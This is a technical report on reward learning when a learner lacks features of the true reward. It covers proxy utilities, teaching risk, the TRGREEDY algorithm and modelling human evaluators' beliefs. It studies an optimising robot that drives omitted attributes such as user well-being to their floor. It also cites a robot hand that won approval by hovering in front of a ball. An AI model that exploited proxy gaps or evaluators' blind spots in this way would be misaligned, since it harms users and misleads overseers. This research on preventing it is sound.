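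Compactness means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad. It fails if utility is s₁ + s₂ and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. The robot can then trade the second attribute for the first, one for one, forever, while utility stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. When utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, and if an extra unit always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resource.

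The recommendation example does not quite fit the theorem, although they present it as an instance. A negative attribute has a positive square, so pushing well-being below zero uses resources instead of freeing them, and utility can never fall below −20. A small change fixes this: an attribute at level s uses s² + s units of resource when s is positive and s units when it is negative, with 100 units available in total as before. Every unit below zero then frees one unit of resource. The best state has 4.52 of each attribute and a utility of 18.1. The table shows where the robot ends up.

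| Floor for diversity and well-being | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| −10 | 7.3 | −5.5 |
| −100 | 11.8 | −176 |
| −1,000 | 31.9 | −1,936 |

### Why an imitator fares differently

Suppose a teacher demonstrates the best state, and an imitator matches it on revenue and engagement quality, the only attributes it sees. The teaching risk is 0.707, because the attributes it can't see carry half of the squared weight. If the floor is −100, the worst matching state has a utility of −191, lower than the optimiser's −176. When utility is scaled so that the weight vector has length one, the loss is exactly the teaching risk times the distance between the two states.

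So imitation does not by itself keep the worst case small. The bound from Haug and colleagues is finite only because it multiplies teaching risk by a finite diameter. In a finite Markov decision process with discounting, feature expectations are bounded, so an optimiser's loss is limited too. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the diameter grows without limit as the floors fall, and so does the bound.

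The optimiser gains revenue from every unit of well-being it gives up, so it always lowers well-being to the floor. The imitator could reach the same disastrous state, which is one of many that match the demonstrated revenue and engagement quality, but it has no reason to lower well-being. Matching those two features takes 50 of the 100 units of resource, which leaves enough for the teacher's levels of diversity and well-being.

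### Updating the objective over time

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The human can then use, as the proxy, the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their current values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Such a robot is hard to build because it must avoid affecting a large and partly unknown list of things.

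The other remedy lets the human watch the robot and, at regular intervals, replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This does not help against a wasteful robot, which might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Switching such a robot off immediately gives the best guarantee. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so helps increase the proxy.

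The human should then put the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy. They prove in Theorem 3 that, close enough to the current state, every efficient gain in this proxy is also a gain in utility, provided that utility is concave, the cost function is convex and both are smooth. In the repaired example, suppose a site has revenue 1, engagement quality 3, and diversity and well-being both 6. The sensitivities are then 1/3, 1/7, 1/13 and 1/13. Giving up one unit of well-being frees 12 units of resource, which would raise revenue from 1 to 3.3. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right proxy at first, but once they have grown past diversity and well-being, the same proxy does harm and the human has to choose other attributes.

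Repeating this keeps improving the world until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the time between updates. Combining the two remedies guarantees the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed.

The method addresses limits on what the human can communicate more than limits on what the human knows. A human who can name only two attributes at a time must still know which two of the L attributes are most sensitive, and an attribute the human has forgotten will never enter the proxy. The robot must also leave the human free to intervene.

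### When the human misses features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) consider a human who fails to see what happened, whereas the results so far concern a machine with an incomplete description. They cite an experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given what these people believed they had seen, the learner could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

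The model has two feature vectors. The human's ontology λ assigns to each trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) the true strength of every feature that the human cares about. The feature belief ε assigns to each observation o the strengths that the human believes are present. With reward weights w, the true return and the human's rating are

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), w⟩

F(o) = ⟨ε(o), w⟩

The learner knows λ, ε and the ratings, but not w. It looks for weights that reproduce the ratings and uses them to evaluate trajectories.

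Let E be the matrix whose rows are the vectors ε(o). If two weight vectors produce the same ratings, their difference v lies in the kernel of E (Ev = 0), and the returns they assign to a trajectory ξ differ by ⟨λ(ξ), v⟩. The ambiguity is the set of return functions ξ ↦ ⟨λ(ξ), v⟩ for all kernel vectors v in a space of weights that the learner considers possible. Lang and Forré call the model complete if the ambiguity contains only zero.

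Their Theorem 2.11 states that the learner can calculate the return of any trajectory from the ratings if the true feature vector of every trajectory is a linear combination of believed feature vectors. If λ(ξ) = Σ z(o) · ε(o), then G(ξ) = Σ z(o) · F(o). The condition is also necessary if the learner rules out no weights in advance.

In one of their examples, a person rates code on four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person sees four pieces of code and believes that their features are

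(0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 3, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 1)

The last piece has features (1, 0, 0, 1), but the person overlooks the vulnerability. Suppose the true weights are (−5, −2, 1, 2). The ratings are then 0, 3, −2 and 2. Given the person's beliefs, these ratings determine the last three weights, but any weight on vulnerabilities fits, including a large positive one. A learner that ignored beliefs and used the true features would infer a weight of 0 on vulnerabilities. That weight fits all four ratings, so the ratings would not reveal the mistake.

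If we add a fifth piece of code with features (1, 0, 0, 1), and the person does notice its vulnerability, they rate it −3, so the learner infers the correct weight of −5. The person still misjudges the fourth piece, but this no longer matters, because the learner knows what the person believed about it.

Knowledge about the weights can replace missing ratings. In another example, a child rates three stories described by four features, and none of the stories is scary. The ratings alone do not determine the weight on scariness. If the learner knows in advance that this weight is the negative of the weight on moral lessons, the three ratings determine all four weights.

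The condition has the same form as the one for zero teaching risk, but the true features replace the true weights, and the rows of E replace the rows of the worldview A. Changes in the kernel of E must not affect the return of any trajectory, just as changes in the kernel of A must not affect the reward.

Teaching risk differs from completeness in two ways. It concerns one reward, which the teacher knows, whereas completeness must hold for every reward the learner has not ruled out. Teaching risk also measures how large the problem is. In the code example, before the fifth rating, the inferred weight on vulnerabilities can be any number, so the error has no upper limit and doesn't distinguish a slightly incomplete model from a hopeless one.

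### Translating between feature sets

Nobody has a full list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré ask when a learner can work with its own features instead. A substitute model covers the human's model if, for any weights the human might have, some weights in the substitute give the same returns and the same ratings. If the substitute is also complete, any weights in it that fit the ratings give the correct returns.

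According to their Theorem 3.5, a linear translation between the feature sets is enough for coverage. The translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the substitute's features into the human's:

Ψ · λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ)

Ψ · ε̂(o) = ε(o)

The hats mark the substitute model. In the first equation, Ψ is like a worldview in reverse, because A turns the teacher's features into the learner's and Ψ recovers the human's features from the substitute's. If such a matrix exists for a learner with worldview A, the learner can express every reward the teacher might have. The second equation also requires the same matrix to translate the human's beliefs, so the substitute must reproduce the human's mistakes as well as the facts.

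Suppose the learner distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability that the person treats as one. A matrix that adds the two features together translates correctly, so the learner's model covers the person's. But the learner now has an extra weight to determine, and if the person has only ever noticed one kind of vulnerability, the weight on the other kind remains undetermined. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so adding features makes completeness harder to achieve even as it makes coverage easier.

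A small gridworld in the paper shows how to avoid this trade-off. A hand moves on a two-by-two grid and should press a button, while the evaluator watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower. A model with a separate reward for every state and action covers the evaluator's model but is ambiguous, because it can reward pressing in one state and punish it equally in the mirror-image state without changing the expected ratings. Requiring equal rewards for states that differ only by rotation or reflection removes the ambiguity and keeps the coverage.

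For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features and beliefs from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots. They hope these models' internal features are rich enough for a linear translation to exist. They suggest this for later experiments, and their theorems do not show that it works.

### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Teaching risk and the belief models both rely on linear rewards. The comparison of teacher and learner does not have to. Let x_T and x_L be their visit counts, and let 𝓡 be the class of rewards that the learner considers possible. The gap between the two policies can be defined as the largest difference that any reward in the class assigns them:

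D(x_T, x_L) = max ⟨r, x_T − x_L⟩, over all r in 𝓡

If the class consists of all rewards ⟨w, Aφ(s)⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, this gap equals ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖, the mismatch in the learner's view. Feature matching is therefore a special case, and the class could also contain neural networks.

When the true reward belongs to the class, the loss is at most D by definition. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this to a learner that sees only a sample of demonstrations, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let Δ be the largest error that the sample causes in the teacher's return under any reward in the class. The learner picks the policy closest to the sample. The teacher's policy is within Δ of the sample, so the learner's policy is too, and the loss between them is at most 2Δ. The bound has an extra term if the learner also favours random behaviour, as maximum entropy methods do.

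When the true reward r* lies outside the class, D no longer limits the loss. A bound is still possible if some reward r in the class comes close. Write h = r* − r for the remainder. In the discounted setting, every policy's visits add up to 1/(1−γ), so

R(π_T) − R(π_L) ≤ D(x_T, x_L) + (max h − min h)/(1−γ)

This separate calculation is similar to teaching risk, with the remainder h corresponding to the hidden part. Adding a constant to every reward does not change its result, so it avoids one of teaching risk's flaws.

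For example, suppose an obstacle sensor detects only whether something is within two metres, and the reward rises evenly from 0 at contact to 1 at four metres and stays at 1 beyond that. The learner can assign any reward to each of the sensor's two readings. The closest fit is 0.25 for "near" and 0.75 for "far", which leaves a remainder between −0.25 and 0.25. With γ = 0.9, a learner that matches the teacher perfectly can lose at most 0.5 · 10 = 5. It loses almost that much if the teacher always stays four metres away and the learner stays just over two metres away.

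A larger class of rewards leaves a smaller remainder, but Δ grows because the class contains more rewards under which a small sample can be misleading. At the extreme, the class of all bounded rewards leaves no remainder, and the learner has to match the teacher's visits to every state.

Another approach bounds the loss without assuming anything about the class that contains the true reward. If the learner reproduces the teacher's whole distribution of trajectories, it earns the same return under any reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the learner's error in this distribution has two parts. One shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is the error of the best policy that any reward in the class can produce, and more data does not reduce it. In the five-cell world, the maximum entropy learner that sees only the middle cell steps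 right from cell 2 with probability 7.7%, however many demonstrations it gets, while the best policy always steps right. The resulting bound on the loss can be too large to be useful.

### Demonstrations in several environments

If one environment leaves the reward unclear, demonstrations in others may help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can be insufficient. If a second environment allows the feature totals of two trajectories to differ in a new direction, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second.

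The proof constructs such weights by adding a multiple of a vector u to the true weights, where u is at right angles to every difference in the first environment but not to all of those in the second. This changes no comparison between trajectories in the first environment, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a comparison in the second.

Their teaching algorithm first selects environments that together reveal as many constraints on the weights as possible, then selects feedback within them. They tested it on 50 simulated grids per domain, holding out 10. On simple grids, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the held-out environments. On grids with lava to avoid, the loss was close to zero. The algorithm needed feedback from only 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the domain and the kind of feedback. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random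 gave worse results in both domains.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses the environments in which the teacher demonstrates. More demonstrations in the available environments reduce one part of the learner's loss in a new environment, but not the part that comes from directions of the reward that none of them reveal. In one experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was 0.029 when it had chosen among ten varied environments and 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one. In another experiment, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. The teacher then wandered at random, which showed that all the other places were equally good.

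Both papers assume that the learner has every feature the reward depends on. Varied environments help it find the right weights on those features, but they do not supply a missing one. For example, the dispatcher's weights were 2/3 on fast roads, 1/3 on shops and −2/3 on schools, but the delivery planner had no schools on its map.

Suppose that in one city, schools are on exactly the streets that have shops. The planner can express the reward perfectly with a weight of 2/3 on fast roads and 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on shops, so the missing feature does no harm there. In a second city, schools are on exactly the fast roads, so the correct weights are 0 on fast roads and 1/3 on shops. A planner that keeps its weights from the first city will choose a fast road without shops, worth 0, over a slow street with shops, worth 1/3.

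Demonstrations from both cities do not solve this, because no single pair of weights is right in both, but they can help detect the problem. If no single pair fits the dispatcher's choices in both cities, a feature may be missing, although an inconsistent dispatcher would have the same effect. The planner could keep separate weights for each city, but neither set would work in a third city where schools are on all kinds of streets. There the planner needs the schools on its map, or a way to learn the missing feature from people, as some robots do.

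## Which features to teach first

If the dispatcher adds schools to the delivery planner's map, the planner's worldview gains a third row, (0, 0, 1). Its kernel then contains only the zero vector, and the teaching risk drops from 0.667 to 0. Haug and colleagues call this "feature teaching". The taught feature is a vector f with one weight for each of the teacher's features. Teaching it adds f as a new row of the worldview A, so the learner also perceives the number ⟨f, φ(s)⟩ in every state s. This could mean installing another sensor on a car or robot, or teaching a person that something they had overlooked is important.

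Teaching a feature never raises the teaching risk, because any change that is invisible to the learner afterwards was already invisible before. If the learner matches a given demonstration perfectly on the features it has, teaching another feature never raises the worst-case gap either, because any policy that matches on the longer list of features also matches on the shorter one. But some features help far more than others.

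### The teachable features

A teacher who could teach any vector would choose f = w*. The learner would then perceive the true reward directly, and its teaching risk would be zero whatever else it perceived. To rule this out, Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher can convey only features from a fixed, finite set of teachable features. For machines, the set may be limited by which sensors exist and what they cost. For people, it may be limited to features they can interpret, meaning simple combinations of things they can observe.

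A new feature can reduce the teaching risk to 0 even if it doesn't resemble w*. Suppose the dispatcher can't buy a map of schools, only one that marks shops and schools with the same symbol. This map adds the row (0, 1, 1). The planner already has the shop locations, so it can subtract them to find the schools, and its teaching risk again drops to 0.

### How TRGREEDY works

TRGREEDY, the algorithm that Haug and colleagues propose, works in rounds:

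1. For each teachable feature not yet taught, the teacher computes the teaching risk that the learner would have with that feature added.
2. The teacher teaches the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. The learner trains a policy to match the teacher's feature expectations as it now perceives them, for example with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.
4. The next round starts from the longer list of features.

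The calculation in step 1 has a simple geometric form. Let h be the hidden part of w*, and let f_h be the part of f that lies in the kernel. The rest of f lies in the row space, so only f_h is new to the learner. Teaching f removes from h whatever points along f_h. If θ is the angle between the lines through h and f_h, then

new teaching risk = ρ · sin θ

TRGREEDY therefore picks the feature whose new part is best aligned with the hidden part of the reward. For the map that mixes shops and schools, the new part f_h is (0, 0, 1), which lies along the hidden part (0, 0, −2/3), so θ is 0 and teaching this feature leaves none of the reward hidden.

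Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the demonstrations or the learner's current policy, so the teacher can work out the whole order of features before teaching begins.

### What the teacher has to know

To run TRGREEDY, the teacher needs w* and the kernel of A, but not the learner's algorithm.

Requiring the teacher to know w* is a strong assumption. A reviewer of the paper by Haug and colleagues objected that inverse reinforcement learning is usually motivated by situations in which nobody can write down the reward. An approximate w* is enough, though. If the teacher's estimate is off by a vector of length δ, the computed teaching risk is off by at most δ, because projection never lengthens a vector. Mistakes about the kernel can cause larger errors. A dispatcher who wrongly believes that the map shows schools will compute a risk of 0 and teach nothing, although the true risk is 0.667.

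A teacher who knows both w* and all of A may not need TRGREEDY, because the teacher could tell the learner the best weights for the features the learner already has. As the discussion of Theorem 2 showed, a learner that optimises those weights needs no demonstrations and loses at most ρ times the diameter, the same bound as for perfect matching. TRGREEDY makes more sense when the teacher knows the reward but the learner can't easily use a list of weights. Haug and colleagues describe such a case as a future possibility, in which a system holds expert knowledge as a reward function and teaches it to people.

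TRGREEDY picks features without using the learner's initial beliefs or learning rate, so wrong estimates of either can't mislead it. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines how such errors affect teachers who choose labelled examples for a learner that sorts items into two classes. If the teacher misjudges each of the learner's initial beliefs by at most 10%, the learner's final error is at most 1.22 times the target. But if the teacher misjudges the learning rate, however slightly, there are tasks on which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. In the paper's tests, the harm from misjudging the learning rate came mainly from the teacher stopping at the wrong moment, which it could avoid by checking the learner's actual progress.

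### Choosing features is a regression problem

Since the squared lengths of the hidden part h and the expressible part e of w* add up to one,

ρ² = 1 − ‖e‖²

The expressible part is the weighted sum of the learner's rows that comes closest to w*, so ρ² is the squared error of a least-squares fit. For a learner that starts with no features, the k teachable features with the lowest teaching risk are the k whose weighted sum best approximates w*. Finding them is a sparse approximation problem. If the learner already has some features, one first removes the part of w* and of every candidate that lies in the learner's row space, then solves the same problem for what is left.

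*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) analyses a statistical version of this problem, in which a researcher picks the k variables that best predict another variable. The best set has the highest R², the share of the variance that the prediction explains. If inner products replace covariances, w* is the variable to predict, the teachable features are the predictors, and R² is ‖e‖², or 1 − ρ². The standard method, forward regression, adds one variable at a time, always the one that raises R² most. TRGREEDY chooses features in the same way, since maximising 1 − ρ² minimises ρ. Haug and colleagues don't draw this connection, but it means that known results on forward regression apply to TRGREEDY.

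In the simplest case, the teachable features are the teacher's own features, taught one at a time, and the learner starts with none of them. Then ρ² is the sum of the squared weights of the features not yet taught, so TRGREEDY teaches them in descending order of absolute weight, and no other set of the same size gives a lower risk. In the five-cell world, it teaches cells 1 and 5, then cells 2 and 4, and the teaching risk falls from 1 to 0.775, 0.447, 0.316 and 0. Cell 3 has zero weight, so the teacher doesn't need to teach it.

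When the features overlap, finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, trace one proof to Natarajan, who used a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. Given a list of triples drawn from n items, the puzzle is to decide whether some of the triples contain every item exactly once. In the equivalent teaching problem, all n of the teacher's features have equal weight, and each teachable sensor responds to three of them. Any n/3 sensors that bring the risk to zero must cover every feature without overlap, which solves the puzzle.

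Finding an approximate solution is also hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Foster and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a close fit, even when k vectors fit the target exactly and the algorithm may use many more than k.

When the problem is small, a computer can check every possible choice of features. There are about 12 million ways to choose 5 features out of 70, but about 400 billion ways to choose 10. TRGREEDY needs only 340 evaluations to choose 5.

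### A greedy mistake

This example and the others below are separate calculations, not results from the papers. The reward weights are proportional to (1, 1, 0), and the learner starts with no features. The teacher can teach (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1).

| Features taught | Fit, 1 − ρ² | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.707 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.577 |
| (1, 1, 1) and either of the others | 0.75 | 0.5 |
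| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

TRGREEDY starts with (1, 1, 1) because it is the best single feature, and ends with a risk of 0.5 after two rounds. The best pair of features brings the risk to 0. A third round would fix the mistake, as would checking, before any teaching, whether swapping a chosen feature for an unused one lowers the risk.

### How far greedy choice can fall short

Das and Kempe limit the size of such mistakes with a number they call the submodularity ratio, γ. A function of sets is submodular if it has diminishing returns, so that an item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one it contains. If the fit were submodular, a group of features could never add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. The submodularity ratio measures how badly this fails:

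γ = min (sum of the gains from adding each feature in S alone to L) / (gain from adding all of S to L)

The minimum is over all subsets L of the features that the greedy algorithm chose, and all sets S of at most k other features. In the example, it is reached when L contains only (1, 1, 1) and S contains the other two features. Added separately, those two features each improve the fit by 0.083, for a total of 0.167. Added together, they improve it by 0.333, so the ratio is 0.167/0.333 = 0.5.

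Das and Kempe prove that the fit after k greedy steps is at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best fit possible with k features. The proof is short:

1. Adding the best k features to those already chosen would bring the fit up to at least the best value. Their joint gain is at least the current shortfall.
2. By the definition of γ, their separate gains add up to at least γ times the shortfall.
3. There are at most k of them, so one must gain at least γ/k times the shortfall. The greedy choice gains at least as much.
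4. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ/k of the shortfall. After k rounds, at most (1 − γ/k)^k remains, which is no more than e^(−γ).

With γ = 0.5, the guarantee is 39% of the best fit, while TRGREEDY reached 75% in the example. Earlier guarantees used the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the features, which is close to zero when some features nearly duplicate others. In the example this eigenvalue is 0.18, so the guarantee would be only 17%. Das and Kempe show that γ is never below the eigenvalue, and they found that γ was much larger on two real data sets and one artificial one. This helps explain why forward regression often works well with strongly correlated variables.

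The guarantee is about the fit, and it is weaker for teaching risk. If some set of k features would bring the risk to zero, the theorem ensures only that ρ ≤ e^(−γ/2) after k rounds, which is 0.61 even when γ is 1. In the five-cell world, a risk of 0.61 would still allow a loss of 0.61 · 8.30 = 5.0. Step 3 of the proof also applies to further rounds, so the limit after m rounds is e^(−γm/2k), and it takes about 4.6k/γ features to guarantee a risk of at most 0.1. *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications* (Das and Kempe, 2018) considers the reverse problem of reaching a target with as few items as possible. When γ isn't close to zero, the greedy algorithm needs at most about log n times the minimum number.

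A more sophisticated algorithm may not have a better guarantee. *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity* (2019) proves that no efficient algorithm improves on 1 − e^(−γ) for every function with submodularity ratio γ, if it can only evaluate the function on chosen sets. The result leaves open whether an algorithm could do better on R², which has much more structure than a general function.

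The same paper extends the greedy algorithm to items with costs, which suits a teacher who has to buy sensors. In each round, the algorithm multiplies each item's gain by a factor that rises to 1 over the rounds, then subtracts the item's cost. With five rounds and γ = 1, the factor starts at 0.41, so an expensive sensor needs a large gain to be chosen early. The teacher must first decide how much money a unit of fit is worth.

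Two sensors may also need the same place, such as a single mounting point on a car's roof. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint*, show that when choices exclude each other like this, the greedy algorithm has no constant guarantee for general functions with γ below 1. In their construction, the greedy algorithm first takes an item that looks twice as valuable as any other, which excludes an item that would have made all the others more valuable. The share of the best value that it achieves then shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. They also point to a randomised greedy algorithm that still achieves at least (1 + 1/γ)^(−2) of the best value, or 11% at γ = 0.5. Their function isn't an R², but the problem also arises in the earlier teaching example if (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) need the same mounting point, because TRGREEDY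 can then no longer repair its first choice in a third round.

### Teaching a feature that has no reward

A feature can be worth teaching even if it doesn't have a large weight in the reward. Suppose a learner in the five-cell world has a single sensor that responds equally to cells 3 and 5, so its worldview is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Its teaching risk is 0.894.

| Cell taught | Raw reward | New teaching risk |
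|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.632 |
| 2 or 4 | −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.837 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.775 |

Cell 3 is worth nothing, but teaching it helps as much as teaching cell 5, and more than teaching cell 2 or 4. Once the learner perceives cell 3 separately, it can subtract that cell's value from the sensor's reading to get the value of cell 5. TRGREEDY handles this case well, teaching cell 1 first and rating cells 3 and 5 equally in the second round.

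Statisticians call a variable like cell 3 a suppressor, because it improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another variable. The fit isn't always submodular because of suppressors. The sensor alone has a fit of 0.2 and cell 3 alone has 0, but together they reach 0.4. Das and Kempe showed earlier that R² is submodular without suppressors.

### Zero risk with fragile sensors

A learner with low teaching risk may still be very sensitive to small errors. Suppose w* = (0.6, 0.8) and the learner perceives only the first feature, so its risk is 0.8. The teacher can teach either (0, 1) or (1, 0.01). Both lower the risk to 0, so TRGREEDY ranks them equally.

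With (0, 1), a learner that matches the teacher to within 0.1, as measured by its own features, loses at most 0.1. With (1, 0.01), it has to work out the second feature from the difference between two almost identical readings, which magnifies any error a hundredfold. In Theorem 1, σ is then only 0.0071, so the bound on the loss is 0.1/0.0071, or about 14. The actual loss can come close to this bound, reaching 11.3 if the environment allows policies that differ enough.

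Das and Kempe's analysis doesn't address this problem because it concerns the fit, not errors in the readings. For features of length one that don't duplicate each other exactly, σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' matrix of inner products. When this eigenvalue is tiny, a learner with few demonstrations can't make use of even an excellent fit. A teacher with rough estimates of the matching error ε and the diameter can choose features by the whole bound in Theorem 1, ε/σ + ρ · diam μ(Π), instead of by ρ alone.

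### Good cells and bad cells look the same

If a learner in the five-cell world starts with no features, cells 1 and 5 tie in the first round of TRGREEDY because both give a teaching risk of 0.775. But the exact gaps showed that after a demonstration of the best policy, the learner may earn as little as −2.09 with cell 1 but is certain to earn 6.20 with cell 5.

The two cells tie because their weights differ only in sign, which doesn't affect teaching risk. Teaching risk is the length of the hidden part of w*, and this is the same for −w*. A teacher whose reward weights were −w* would therefore compute the same risks and teach the same features, even though the best demonstration would be different. In this world a learner needs to recognise the cell that the demonstrated policy tries to reach, but teaching risk doesn't distinguish that cell from the one the policy avoids.

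Adding a constant to every reward does not change behaviour, but it can break the tie in favour of the wrong cell. The table shows the learner's guaranteed return, under the original rewards, after each round of TRGREEDY if the teacher then demonstrates the best policy.

| Added to every reward | First three cells taught | Worst return after one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with the tie going to cell 5 | 5, 1, then 2 or 4 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
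| 0, with the tie going to cell 1 | 1, 5, then 2 or 4 | −2.09 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 6.20 |
| −1 | 1, 2, 3 | −2.09 | 2.09 | 6.20 |

Subtracting 1 gives the best cell a weight of zero, so TRGREEDY selects it last. The learner then needs three features to guarantee the reward that cell 5 alone would have guaranteed. Subtracting the average weight first, as in the repair for one-hot features, prevents this, but cells 1 and 5 still tie.

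### Choosing by the exact gap

In a small world, the teacher can avoid these problems by using the linear program to compute the worst-case gap for each candidate feature, then teaching the feature that reduces the gap most. In the five-cell world, the teacher picks cell 5 first and stops there, because the gap is then zero. This method requires the teacher to know how the environment works, choose the demonstration beforehand, and solve one linear program per candidate in every round.

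Choosing features greedily by the exact gap can also fail, because sometimes no single feature reduces the gap. Suppose a van can take one of three routes. One passes no schools or hospitals, another passes schools with a discounted total of 10, and the third passes hospitals with the same total. The dispatcher dislikes both equally, so the weights are (−0.71, −0.71), and demonstrates the first route. A planner that perceives neither feature can lose 7.1. If it learns only about schools, it can still take the hospital route and lose 7.1, and if it learns only about hospitals, it can lose the same amount on the school route. The gap falls to zero only when the planner learns both features, so a teacher who looks one step ahead sees no benefit in teaching either. Teaching risk, by contrast, falls from 1 to 0.71 with the first feature and to 0 with the second.

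A reasonable compromise is to choose features by the exact gap and use teaching risk when no single feature lowers it. When there are too many states to solve the linear program, or the teacher is preparing a learner for environments it hasn't seen, the teacher has to rely on teaching risk alone.

### Why features should come before demonstrations

More demonstrations reduce the learner's matching error but do nothing about the hidden part of the reward. This alone would be a reason to teach features early, and the five-cell world illustrates two practical reasons as well.

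The best demonstration depends on what the learner perceives. For a learner that perceives only cell 3, the safest demonstration is the policy that never enters the middle, which earns 1.33. If the teacher demonstrates this policy and then teaches cell 5, the learner can perceive enough to reproduce the policy exactly, so it earns 1.33. If the teacher instead teaches cell 5 first and then demonstrates the best policy, the learner earns 6.20.

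Old demonstrations may also be unusable once the learner has a new feature. TRGREEDY retrains the learner after every new feature, which is easy if the teacher can supply the demonstrated feature expectations for the learner's updated features. But a robot that recorded its demonstrations before someone installed a sensor has no readings from that sensor, so a person may have to demonstrate the task again.

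Work on robots gives another reason to teach features before giving demonstrations. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that a robot which learns features and their weights together from demonstrations has too many ways to explain what it saw. A person who carries a cup around a laptop might want to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright or follow a curved path. The researchers therefore have people teach each feature separately before giving demonstrations. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) reports that even imperfect features taught by users led to more accurate rewards than learning everything from demonstrations. The robot learns approximations of these features, whereas TRGREEDY assumes that each new row arrives without error.

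Demonstrations can still be useful early on, when the teacher doesn't know what the learner is missing. Bobu and colleagues also consider a robot that starts with some features and acts while a person corrects it. When the robot detects that its features are incomplete, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also starts with demonstrations, but for a different purpose. The robot already has a list of features. If a person's demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was concentrating on something else. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour in which the feature does or doesn't matter. It then names the features the person probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations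 that take them into account.

In this report's terms, that robot can have a teaching risk of zero and still lack the right weights. The method can't find a feature missing from the list. A robot that doesn't measure its distance from the laptop can't detect that the distance varies, so someone has to teach it that feature first.

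## Experiments in simulated worlds

Theorem 1 bounds the learner's worst-case loss. To test an actual algorithm, Haug and colleagues ran three experiments on square grids, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. They divided each grid into regions of 2 by 2 squares. Each region has a feature that is 1 while the agent is inside it and 0 otherwise, so a 20-by-20 grid has 100 features. In all three experiments, the learner used a variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to match the teacher's feature expectations.

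The experiments measured the learner's relative performance, a scale on which the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Chance level is 0.5 if positive and negative reward weights are equally likely. A learner that ignores the demonstrations then gets this score on average, because reversing the sign of every weight turns a policy's score of 0.7, for example, into 0.3.

### Performance at different levels of risk

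The largest experiment used the 20-by-20 grid. For every number of sensors from 1 to 100, Haug and colleagues drew five random worldview matrices with that many rows, 500 in total, and paired each with new random reward weights. For each worldview, a teacher demonstrated an optimal policy and the learner trained once, giving one point in a plot of relative performance against teaching risk. Haug and colleagues made a plot for each of the discount factors 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

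In all three plots, the spread of scores narrows as the teaching risk falls. But many learners with high risk also scored well, so the paper calls the bound overly conservative.

High scores at high risk were more common with larger discount factors. With γ = 0.5, the first two steps carry 75% of the total weight, so the agent has to know which of the regions around it are good. With γ = 0.9 they carry only 19%, and the agent can do well by finding one good region, even a distant one.

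The narrowing fits the theory, but the experiment can't separate the effect of teaching risk from that of the number of sensors. If the entries of a worldview matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution, its teaching risk is close to √(1 − ℓ/100), where ℓ is the number of rows, one per sensor. With 50 sensors, about two thirds of the risks fall between 0.66 and 0.76. Plotting the scores against the number of sensors would therefore have produced nearly the same graph. A better test would compare learners with the same number of sensors but different risks.

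### Why high risk did so little harm

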